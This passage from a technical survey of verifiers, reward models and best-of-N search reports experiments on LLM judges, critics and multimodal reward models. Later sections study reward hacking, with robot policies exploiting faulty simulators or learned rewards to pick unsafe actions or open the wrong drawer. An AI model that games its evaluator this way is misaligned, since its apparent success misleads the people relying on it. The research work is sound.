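| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments and filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The scalar baseline beat DeepSeek-GRM on both PPE benchmarks, even when DeepSeek-GRM used 32 filtered judgments. With one judgment, more than half of DeepSeek-GRM's deficit on PPE Correctness came from programming problems. It picked the right program 50% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 69% for the scalar baseline. DeepSeek-GRM did better on RMB's harmlessness pairs, where it was right 76% of the time and the scalar baseline 51%.

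The scalar baseline's RewardBench score may be a misprint. Its four category scores average 87.1%, the figure printed for another scalar model in the paper. With 87.1%, its overall average would be 70.0%, the same as DeepSeek-GRM's with a single judgment. DeepSeek-GRM's overall lead would then come entirely from repeated judgments and filtering.

When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer for reference, its accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. Its main difficulty on this benchmark is therefore working out the right answer, and stating criteria doesn't give it that answer.

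The filter reintroduced some of the strengths and weaknesses of scalar models. When only the filter's top-rated critique counted, accuracy on PPE Correctness rose to 65.2%, close to the scalar baseline, but accuracy on RMB fell to 65.2%, well below the 70.3% reached when half of the critiques counted.

One experiment gives some evidence that training a judge on maths comparisons also helps it judge chat. Leaving all maths comparisons out of the training data lowered DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, but by only 1.3 points on its reasoning questions. The experiment didn't include a scalar reward model, which might have benefited as much from the maths comparisons.

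### Critics under growing distribution shift

Shan and colleagues came closer to the ideal test of transfer, although their models were built for reinforcement learning. A critic predicts how likely a generator is to reach the right answer from a partial solution, so that training can reward the steps that helped. A step score in a search estimates something similar, but the critic's prediction applies to only one generator.

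A discriminative critic outputs its prediction directly, while their generative critic writes out its reasoning and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10. They trained both kinds from Qwen3 models on maths problems from the DeepScaleR collection to predict the success of Qwen3-8B-Base. They then estimated the true chance of success by sampling several continuations of each partial solution. The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions, with chances on a scale from 0 to 1.

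| Test problems | Distribution shift | Discriminative | Generative | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (maths) | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH500 (easier maths) | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 (harder maths) | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science) | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The generative critic's relative advantage was larger on all three unfamiliar datasets. But even under the greatest shift, on AIME and GPQA, the discriminative critic's errors were smaller than on familiar problems. On AIME, this may be because the generator rarely succeeds, so any prediction close to zero has a small squared error. The results fit the idea that reasoning helps transfer, but problem difficulty also affects the comparison.

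The critics also had to pick the most promising of several next segments of a solution. The generative critic was clearly better at this, but it was still usually wrong when there were eight candidates. With two candidates, it chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the discriminative critic. With eight, it chose correctly 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the discriminative critic and 12.5% for random guessing.

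Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size. The generative critics improved steadily with size, while the discriminative ones hardly improved and had errors that varied a lot between runs. This is consistent with the argument from complexity theory, though it doesn't prove that a lack of sequential steps caused the difference.

A critic also needs information about the generator whose success it is predicting. The trained generative critic had an error of 0.051 when its prompt stated the generator's size and average success rate, and 0.058 without that information. GPT-5, prompted with the same information but not trained for the task, had an error of 0.129.

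### Finer scores and separate criteria

A judge that prints one whole number discards information. Suppose it gives candidate A a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and candidate B a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 9. It would print 8 for both, but the average score weighted by probability is 8.4 for A and 8.3 for B.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these averages to build a judge without training a new model. A prompted language model compares two attempts at a task, and the method uses the probabilities the model assigns to each score on a 20-point scale. The method repeats the judgment several times and uses a separate prompt for each criterion. For coding agents, the criteria are whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs show signs of failure.

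They measured each change on pairs of attempts at command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench V2, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Change | Pairwise accuracy before | Pairwise accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 score token to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 judgment to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

These gains overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. A judge that gave whole-number scores tied on 27% of pairs when it judged once and on 5.5% when it judged 16 times, so much of the benefit of repeated judging came from breaking ties.

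In one pair of attempts, both agents had sped up a slow database query, but only one had checked its result properly. A judge that gave whole-number scores on a five-point scale compared the attempts 100 times. It preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied the two 88 times, so breaking ties at random would make it right 56% of the time. When the judge used probabilities on a 20-point scale, it was right 77 times and wrong 23 times.

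For best-of-N, Kwok and colleagues combined all three changes, so the contribution of each to the final choice is unknown.

| Benchmark | N | Single attempt | With the judge | Oracle | Share of oracle gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

An oracle would have added another 5.6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, of which about 74 were solved with a single attempt and 77 with the judge, and about 82 would have been solved with an oracle. On SWE-bench Verified, the three attempts came from three different generators, and always using the best generator would have given 76.8%, 1.4 points less than the judge achieved.

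### Repeated judgments repeat some errors

Repeating a judgment, like averaging an ensemble, can't remove an error that recurs in every judgment. The earlier verifier accepts 60% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, so rejection sampling is 72% accurate when the generator is right 30% of the time. If the search instead requires at least two of three judgments to accept a solution, and their errors are independent, the verifier accepts 65% of correct solutions and 2.8% of wrong ones, and accuracy rises to 91%.

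If the judge accepts 5% of wrong solutions every time, and only its remaining false positives are random, three judgments give 83%. Even unlimited judgments can't give more than 90%, because that 5% always passes.

Measured accuracy plateaus similarly. Sixteen judgments raised the accuracy of Kwok and colleagues' judge by 2.8 points, but it still misordered more than a fifth of the pairs. The researchers attribute the diminishing gains to correlated biases on harder examples. Better reasoning helped more than repetition. When GPT-5.5 wrote the reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the score probabilities, a single judgment was right 80.1% of the time, and 16 judgments raised this to only 81.2%.

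DeepSeek-GRM's average rose from 67.9% with one randomly sampled judgment to 70.6% with eight, but only to 71.0% with 32. On the programming problems, where its accuracy was near chance, it scored 50.0% with eight judgments and 49.9% with 32. The filter raised this only to 50.8%.

### Checking with tools

A judge can get evidence from outside its own reasoning. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) gives a prompted language model access to a Python interpreter, a symbolic solver for logic and a search engine. The judge first lists the known facts and the goal, splits the solution into steps, and checks that it is complete and consistent. It then solves the problem with a suitable tool and compares the results.

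On Beth's cookies, a short Python program would return 6, which differs from the answer of 5. Its result would match that of the attempt that added four and two, so the first check would still be needed to catch the bad reasoning. The tool also solves the problem as the judge has written it, so the calculation may not reveal that the judge misread the question.

With GPT-4o as both generator and judge, the tools helped most on MATH, where VerifiAgent classified 85% of solutions correctly, compared with 75% for a simple verification prompt. The figures were 84% and 78% on StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, and 76% and 75% on the logic problems in FOLIO. VerifiAgent's precision and recall on MATH imply that it still accepted about a third of the wrong solutions.

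Han and colleagues also used VerifiAgent for rejection sampling, and took a majority vote if no solution passed before the limit. The table gives accuracy on MATH, with the average number of draws in brackets. Majority voting used at most ten draws. All these models are old by today's standards.

| Generator | Single draw | Majority vote | GPT-4o as judge | o1-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
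| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 73.5% | 74.0% (1.5) | 78.0% (1.8) |
| o3-mini | 87.9% | 91.1% | 88.3% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.3% | 68.3% | 69.7% (2.0) | 71.1% (2.2) |

Calculating the exact share of the oracle gain would require pass@N, but assuming pass@N is 100%, its highest possible value, gives a minimum share. With GPT-4o as the generator, VerifiAgent captured at least 15% of the gain when GPT-4o was the judge and at least 28% when o1-mini was.

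### Combining weak verifiers

Another way to get independent evidence is to ask several different models. A plain average, as in the ensembles of scalar reward models discussed earlier, gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) tested 33 reward models and prompted judges, whose success rates at selecting answers differed by up to 37.5%. Weighting the verifiers using full correctness labels beat a plain average by up to 11.2 percentage points. With only 1% of those labels, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

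Their method, Weaver, estimates the weights with almost no labels. It turns each verifier's scores into votes to accept or reject, discards the least useful verifiers, and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. It uses a handful of labelled questions to estimate the overall proportion of correct outputs.

To see how agreement can reveal accuracy, suppose half of all outputs are correct and three verifiers are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, on correct and wrong outputs alike. If their errors are independent, the first two agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of outputs. The first and third agree on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Let a₁ be the first verifier's accuracy and A₁₂ the rate at which the first two agree. Then

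(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1) = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64,

which gives a₁ = 90% if the verifier is better than chance. No one had to label an output as right or wrong. The accuracies then determine the weights. If the first verifier accepts an output and the other two reject it, the odds that it is correct are 9 to 4 × 1.5, or 60%.

The calculation fails when verifiers share errors. Suppose the second and third are copies of one model that is right 60% of the time. They always agree, so the same formula estimates their accuracy at 100% and the much better first verifier's at 58%. Weaver combines many more verifiers and filters them, so such an extreme failure is unlikely. But verifiers that share some errors can still look more accurate than they are.

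With Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the generator, Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and maths tasks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report this as a 14.5% improvement over a single draw, and elsewhere as a 14.5% reduction of the gap to an oracle. The figure is probably in percentage points, because they compare it with the 14.3-point jump from GPT-4o to o3-mini. If both figures cover the same tasks, a single draw was right about 73% of the time, and Weaver achieved at least 54% of the gain an oracle would have. If 14.5% is instead a relative improvement, that minimum falls to 47%.

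### When the judge resembles the generator

A judge built from the same model as the generator may make the same mistakes. If a model treats a dozen as ten, it can write the wrong solution to Beth's problem and then approve it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also note that language model judges have a known bias toward their own outputs.

A rough comparison of VerifiAgent's results shows no consistent penalty when a model judges its own solutions. On MATH, the search removed 15% of the errors made with single draws when GPT-4o judged its own solutions, and 20% when it judged Llama's. The search removed a larger share of errors from GPT-4o's own solutions than from Llama's on ProverQA, a set of logic problems (8% and 5%), and on StrategyQA (11% and 8%). However, the comparison covers only two generators of different strength, and the tools may have caught mistakes that GPT-4o would have missed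 by reasoning alone.

The judge's ability seems to have mattered more in these experiments. On MATH, GPT-4o removed only 3% of the stronger o3-mini's errors, while o1-mini removed 29%. A weaker judge can still be useful, since Gemini 2.5 Flash improved GPT-5.5's results on Terminal-Bench. Looking for flaws in the logs of a finished attempt may be easier than completing the task.

A cleaner test would have one judge score solutions from two generators, one related to the judge and one unrelated, that are equally accurate on each problem. It would then compare how many wrong solutions the judge accepts from each.

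### Judging or sampling

Compute used for judging could instead be used to generate more samples. The better use depends on why the search fails. If no candidate is correct, only more samples or a better generator can help. If a correct candidate is usually there but the judge misses it, better judging may help more, as it did in the example with three independent judgments.

Judging can take a lot of compute. Kwok and colleagues normally use eight judgments for each of three criteria, or 24 for every pair of candidates, so comparing all ten pairs among five candidates takes 240 judgments. For each judgment, the judge has to read two complete attempts, which can be long when an agent has used many tools.

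To make fewer comparisons, they first compare each candidate with two others, then only with the few that did best. They tested this with 20 attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. A single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. The table shows how accuracy rose with the total number of pairs compared.

| Pairs compared | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2,570 | 65.8% |
| 4,723 | 66.2% |
| 9,630 | 67.1% |
| 13,111 (full tournament) | 67.4% |

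The smallest number of comparisons produced most of the improvement, and five times as many added only 1.6 points. A full tournament is therefore hard to justify when compute is limited. The number of attempts was fixed at 20, so the experiment doesn't show whether more attempts would have been a better use of the same compute.

VerifiAgent uses more computation for judging and less for sampling. With GPT-4o as both generator and judge, it did slightly better on MATH than a majority vote over ten samples while using 1.5 samples on average, and Han and colleagues report a lower total cost. With o3-mini as the generator, VerifiAgent with the same judge reached 88.3%, below the 91.1% from majority voting, so majority voting was the better choice there if accuracy mattered more than cost.

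Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that beating majority voting can take 10 to 128 times the compute per question. Running 33 verifiers on every candidate adds to this, so they trained a network with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute for verification by up to 99.97%, which lets a search score many more samples with the same compute. But the small network outputs a score directly and learned to do so from a particular set of outputs, so it may have the same trouble with new subjects and generators as other scalar reward models.

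## Images, video, sound and robot actions

Best-of-N works the same way when the candidates are pictures, video clips or movements, but the best candidate is harder to identify. A picture can match its description and still be ugly, and a robot can put an apple on a plate but hit someone's hand on the way. A single score has to combine several criteria, and a search can raise the score by improving one at the expense of another.

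Reward models for these outputs also have fewer human preferences to learn from, especially for sound and 3D objects. True quality takes more time and work to measure, too. A program can check thousands of maths solutions against an answer key in seconds, but people have to look at every picture, and a robot has to carry out a movement before anyone knows whether it works. Many studies therefore score results with a second model or a simulator instead of measuring true quality.

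### Searching for a better picture

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. Using more steps stops helping after a few dozen. With a suitable sampling method, the starting noise fully determines the picture, so Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, search for better noise instead. They compare three methods:

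- Random search draws many starting noises, finishes a picture from each and keeps the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N.
- Zero-order search starts from one noise, tries several others close to it, moves to the best of these and repeats.
- Search over paths removes part of the noise from several pictures, adds different fresh noise to copies of each, and removes a little more than it added. It then keeps the highest-scoring pictures and repeats, much like beam search.

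Verifiers usually can't score noisy pictures, so search over paths gives them the generator's prediction of the finished picture.

The first experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photos sorted into classes. The verifier was an image classifier, and the search kept the picture with the highest score for the requested class. As the search got longer, the pictures became less varied, because the classifier scores each picture separately and so doesn't reward variety. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. Zero-order search and search over paths lost less variety because they stay closer to where they started. Someone who wants a hundred pictures would notice the loss, though it might not be apparent to someone who wants only one.

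The text-to-image experiments used the generator FLUX.1-dev and three learned verifiers. The Aesthetic Score Predictor rates visual quality from the image alone. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the description, and ImageReward was trained on human ratings and rankings that cover both quality and match. An ensemble ranks the candidates with each verifier and picks the candidate with the best average rank.

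The table shows the results of random search on the 200 descriptions in the DrawBench test set, with enough compute for 96 pictures per description. The last column shows the grades, from 0 to 100, that Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the chosen pictures.

| Verifier used in the search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
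| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Searching with the aesthetic verifier lowered CLIPScore, and searching with CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score, but each fell by only 2% to 3%. Ma and colleagues explain that search leaves the generator unchanged, so the generator could have produced even the winning picture without it. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a generator heavily on either score can make it produce only one kind of picture.

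Gemini's grade rose with every verifier, so the experiment shows a tradeoff between dimensions rather than a fall in overall quality. However, Gemini's grade is a stand-in for human judgment and may share some of the verifiers' biases. The other two search methods raised the scores they were optimising a little less than random search did, and Gemini also graded their pictures lower.

The best verifier depends on the task. On T2I-CompBench, which tests whether pictures show the right colours, shapes and arrangements, the aesthetic verifier reduced the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while ImageReward raised it to 0.74. ImageReward also beat the ensemble in all six categories. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the ensemble's aesthetic component, which rewards something the benchmark doesn't measure.

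Later methods often search during denoising, so they must score unfinished outputs, which is difficult in the same way as scoring unfinished maths solutions. *TTS-VAR* (2025) describes how Oshima and colleagues predict the finished picture with several denoising steps instead of one, because a clearer picture is easier to verify. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists methods that branch or resample unfinished pictures, including a form of particle filtering, and notes that their benefit depends on the quality of the evaluator.

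### Robot actions and a faulty simulator

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that follows written instructions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-N with one such model, π0.5, in simulation. The tasks came from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which a robot must handle objects properly and avoid obstacles and human hands. Twenty tasks at three difficulty levels gave 60 cases, each repeated ten times.

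At each decision, the search worked as follows:

1. The policy proposed N short sequences of movements, with N between 1 and 75.
2. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence over five control steps.
3. A scoring rule gave equal weight to safety and progress on the task.
4. The robot carried out the sequence with the highest score, and the process started again.

This verifier is a simulator, not a learned model. The researchers added errors to it on purpose so they could compare each prediction with what really happened. One version added random errors to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. A perfect verifier used the same scoring rule without these errors.

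An episode counts as a safe completion if the robot finishes the task without breaking any safety constraint. The table gives the results over all 60 cases.

| Verifier | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Position errors | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
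| Average of the three imperfect verifiers | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, the imperfect verifiers achieved 53% of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion but only 21% of its reduction in violations. Each imperfect verifier's result comes from 600 episodes, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

Results on some groups of tasks got clearly worse as N grew. On the hardest tasks involving human hands, when the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. On the easiest obstacle tasks, with the same error, safe completion fell from 34% to 14% between N = 30 and N = 50, then partly recovered.

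Individual tasks changed even more. With position errors, the robot safely handed over a soda can in five of ten episodes at N = 5 but one of ten at N = 75. When it had to place a banana with an arm that responded too weakly in the simulator, it finished the task every time, but episodes with violations rose from four in ten at N = 5 to eight in ten at N = 50. In a task with a frying pan, the predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 at N = 5 to 0.196 at N = 75, while their true score stayed close to zero. With the perfect verifier, the robot completed this task safely in every episode.

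Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, so they show what can happen but not how often. With 18 repetitions instead of ten, the decline on the hand tasks remained (from 77% to 64%), but the decline on the obstacle tasks was weaker. The predicted score also fell between N = 30 and N = 75 in both groups, so neither group fits the usual pattern of overoptimisation.

### Unsafe actions that look safe

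The search can choose an unsafe action even when the verifier predicts the danger. Under the scoring rule, picking up an object adds 0.2, while a violation lasting one control step subtracts 0.1, so an action that does both can still be chosen. Because this comes from the weights, it can happen even with the perfect verifier. In other cases, the verifier wrongly predicts no violation.

To isolate these missed violations, Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that discards every action predicted to be unsafe and then picks the remaining action with the most progress. They applied it to saved decisions from 40 of the cases, using the verifier with position errors. The rule still picked an unsafe action in 95 decisions when it had five candidates to choose from, and in 161 when it had 75. Part of the increase may come from 268 decisions that the five-candidate count leaves out because all five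 candidates were predicted to be unsafe.

With the other two simulator errors, missed violations rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42 as N grew. These are few among up to 16,000 decisions per error, but a single violation makes an episode unsafe. A filter based on the same predictions cannot remove the missed violations.

They also tried two remedies with N fixed at 75. Soft best-of-N, which picks high-scoring candidates more often without always taking the top one, helped with errors in the arm's response. At the best settings, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly, while violations fell to 5.2% and 7.2% respectively. With position errors, the best setting raised safe completion only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single setting was best for every error and both measures.

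Soft selection with two of the faulty simulators achieved slightly more safe completions than best-of-75 with the perfect verifier. The difference may be chance, but it may also arise because the perfect verifier predicts only five control steps, and an action that looks best over that period can cause trouble later.

The other remedy was to change the weights on safety and progress by fitting them to true scores from saved decisions. With the new weights, safe completion on the hand tasks that had got worse rose from 80% to 86% as N increased from 30 to 75. Over all the evaluation cases, the results were mixed. Compared with soft selection using the original weights, the new weights raised safe completion from 52.3% to 53.9% when the arm responded too strongly, but lowered it from 54.2% to 48.8% when the arm responded too weakly. With position errors, safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%,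 but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. The fitted weight on safety was zero in that case, so the search ignored predicted violations.

### Planning against learned rewards

The same problem occurs with learned reward models. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, trained small reward models on comparisons between clips of simulated robots. Their planner started from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations or earlier runs. At each step, it made 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan, scored them, and carried out the first action of their weighted average. Hard search gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring plan, while gentle search spreads it more evenly.

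The planner used the true simulator to predict each plan's outcome, so it only had to learn the scores. The table shows the average true reward per episode.

| Task and labels | Imitation policy alone | Perfect scores, hard search | Learned scores, gentle search | Learned scores, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopping robot, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
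| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

Harder search with learned scores lowered the true reward in every row. For the hopping robot, harder search also lowered it with perfect scores, because the robot often fell over after the 20 steps that the planner considers. Its decline therefore can't be attributed entirely to the reward model. But on another task, opening a window, search with learned scores raised the reward from 295 to between 375 and 392.

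The human labels for the drawer gave the worst result, even though they were accurate. When the labeller expressed a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time, and the reward model ranked 97% of new pairs correctly. Yet hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs. Bakshi and Bose trace the failure to 55 pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart. When they ordered all 300 pairs by true reward, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs, but when they left out the 55 close pairs, it never did. The planner chooses among small variations of one plan, so it depends on the close comparisons that people find difficult.

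Accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to performance. The reward model for the drawer task trained on 500 synthetic labels ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with true reward across the planner's proposals. A reward model that used camera images ranked 87% of held-out pairs correctly, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only one of ten runs.

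Best-of-N failed in a similar way. On the drawer task, a single noisy action scored 755, but the best of 16 noisy actions, chosen by a verifier trained on 500 comparisons, scored only 530. When the verifier was trained on 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a single noisy action for every N tested.

### How much search a robot's reward model can support

Bakshi and Bose also prove how much a search can gain in the worst case. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward model's error across the proposed plans, and let s measure how unevenly the search weights them. The average true gain over a random proposal is then at least

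estimated gain − σ·s.

Picking at random from the best k of N plans gives s = √(N/k − 1). Suppose the scores of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The top plan scores about 2.8 above the mean, but s is 16, so the guaranteed gain is 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2. The top half averages 0.8 above the mean and s is 1, so picking at random from that half guarantees a gain of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no search can guarantee any gain.

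The best guarantee comes from weights that grow linearly with the score above a cutoff, as in InferenceTimePessimism. To set the cutoff, the planner has to know σ. Disagreement within an ensemble underestimated it by a factor of up to 2.8, because the members share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead rank 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and count how often the reward model agrees. If it agrees on a fraction c of the pairs, they estimate the correlation between its scores and true reward as

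ρ = sin(π(c − ½)),

and σ as √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores. With agreement on 60 pairs, ρ is 0.31 and σ is 95% of that standard deviation, so the search stays very gentle. With agreement on 50 or fewer, it doesn't search at all.

When the ranking used the true reward, this method completed every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's reward. It therefore prevented most of the damage, but was still no better on these tasks than the imitation policy without search. It also lost some of the benefit on the window task.

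For a real robot, a person would have to rank the pairs. When the labeller whose comparisons had trained the reward model also ranked the 100 pairs, the method relied too heavily on the scores and opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. Correcting for the many pairs this labeller called ties brought successes back to ten out of ten. When the other labeller ranked the pairs, the method barely searched and opened the drawer every time.

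Labelling the planner's own attempts helped more. When these new labels made up half of the 500 drawer labels, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. Also penalising disagreement within an ensemble raised the score to 975, above the imitation policy's 898.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Some errors are hard to notice because the search or training also makes the robot more successful. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that score a robot's performance from camera images and an instruction. It used these scores to train a policy, not to select actions at test time. One task was to open the middle drawer of several.

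Training with a reward model called Robometer raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training with the simulator's own signal for task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, gave results similar to Robometer's.

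Robometer's AUROC was 0.85 for telling successes from all failures, but 0.54, close to chance, for telling them from wrong-object failures. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures were attempts that achieved little, and these were easy to tell from successes. Before training, successes had an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32.

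Luo and colleagues show that mild optimisation makes an outcome more common if its average score is above that of the outcomes it can replace, so wrong-object failures can increase without outscoring successes. Their formula multiplies an attempt's original probability by e^(score/T), and soft best-of-N approaches the same result as the number of samples grows. Before training, 17% of attempts succeeded and 14% opened the wrong drawer. The study didn't test soft selection, but a calculation that gives every attempt the average score for its type suggests that selection at T = 0.5 would raise success to 30% and wrong-object failures to 23%.

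Robometer's effect also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials with policies trained against Robometer in simulation, success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, but wrong-object failures also rose, from 8.3% to 24.2%. Policies trained on the completion signal had a success rate of 20.0% and a wrong-object failure rate of 10.0%.

The formula suggests running the original policy before any optimisation, labelling its failures by type and comparing the average score of each type. This test correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine studies, and seven of the predictions were made before training. In one task where the robot had to stack a particular cube, the test predicted which of three arrangements would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often. In that arrangement, the rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%.

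Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation that needs no labels. After each attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position, rendered the images again and scored the new images. An attempt that had opened the wrong drawer then looked as if it had achieved nothing. On the physical robot, policies trained this way succeeded in 18.3% of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 10.8%. The fix requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, so a robot can't apply it directly to its camera images.

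### One reward model for pictures and video

A separate reward model for each kind of output needs its own preference data, while a shared model might learn something from pictures that helps it judge video. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* with UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained on about 236,000 examples. Some were judgments of generated pictures and videos, and others were judgments of written answers to questions about pictures and videos, which they call understanding tasks.

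The model can score one output or compare two. The table shows how well versions trained on different data agreed with preference labels, in percent.

| Training data | Picture understanding | Video understanding | Picture generation | Video generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 48.2 | 53.2 | 50.2 |
| Picture understanding | 47.4 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 52.5 |
| Video understanding | 40.2 | 74.2 | 57.5 | 57.8 |
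| Picture generation | 41.0 | 55.8 | 64.0 | 55.2 |
| Video generation | 36.0 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 62.4 |
| All four | 66.1 | 84.0 | 70.9 | 79.3 |

Training on any one task improved all the others, and training on all four worked best. Some of the transfer may come from learning how to give a verdict at all, since the untrained model scored near or below chance.

Longer training doesn't explain the advantage of joint training. When Wang and colleagues trained the single-task versions for as many steps as UnifiedReward, those versions improved by only 0.7 to 1.6 points. But their training repeated the same examples, while UnifiedReward's included many different ones, so its advantage could come from more data, from training on several tasks, or both.

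Joint training can also reduce accuracy on a task that has less data than the others. With 10,000 examples of each task, accuracy on video generation was 71.5%. Tripling the data for the other three tasks lowered it to 69.8%, and tripling the video generation data as well raised it to 72.9%. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents a successor, UnifiedReward-Think, that generates a long chain of thought before giving a judgment.

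### Adding sound, 3D objects and written criteria

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to nine tasks and let users state what they want. Given two pictures of a forest, one user may prefer muted colours and another may want every requested animal to be visible. The reward model takes the user's criterion as input along with the outputs, so its ranking can change with the user.

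Their benchmark contains 3,725 pairs, each labelled by three people. They trained a scalar reward model, Omni-RewardModel-BT, on 317,000 pairs, of which 69,000 had a written criterion. The training data covered text, picture understanding, and picture and video generation, but not video understanding, sound, 3D objects or picture editing. They also trained a generative judge, Omni-RewardModel-R1, on 10,000 pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when ties are left out, so guessing would score 50%. The first column is the model they used as the base for the scalar reward model.

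| Task | Before training | Scalar model | Generative judge | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 74.0 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 86.9 |
| Picture understanding | 66.1 | 72.8 | 69.5 | 75.6 |
| Video understanding | 71.6 | 79.5 | 75.5 | 77.1 |
| Sound understanding | 69.8 | 75.5 | not tested | 71.0 |
| Picture generation | 58.5 | 67.1 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| Video generation | 61.2 | 72.8 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| Sound generation | 54.8 | 66.4 | not tested | 53.3 |
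| 3D generation | 54.9 | 77.7 | 72.4 | 77.7 |
| Picture editing | 48.8 | 65.7 | 55.6 | 73.9 |

The scalar model improved on every task, including the five for which it had no training data. It judged 3D objects from pictures taken from several angles, which makes its gain on them less surprising. Sound is a better test of transfer. The model beat GPT-4o on both sound tasks, but it still chose the worse of two generated sounds a third of the time.

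Jin and colleagues trained narrower versions to find out what joint training contributed. The numbers in the next table are lower because it includes ties as a third possible answer.

| Task | Text data only | Picture understanding data only | Picture and video generation data only | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 74.3 | 74.5 | 52.3 | 75.3 |
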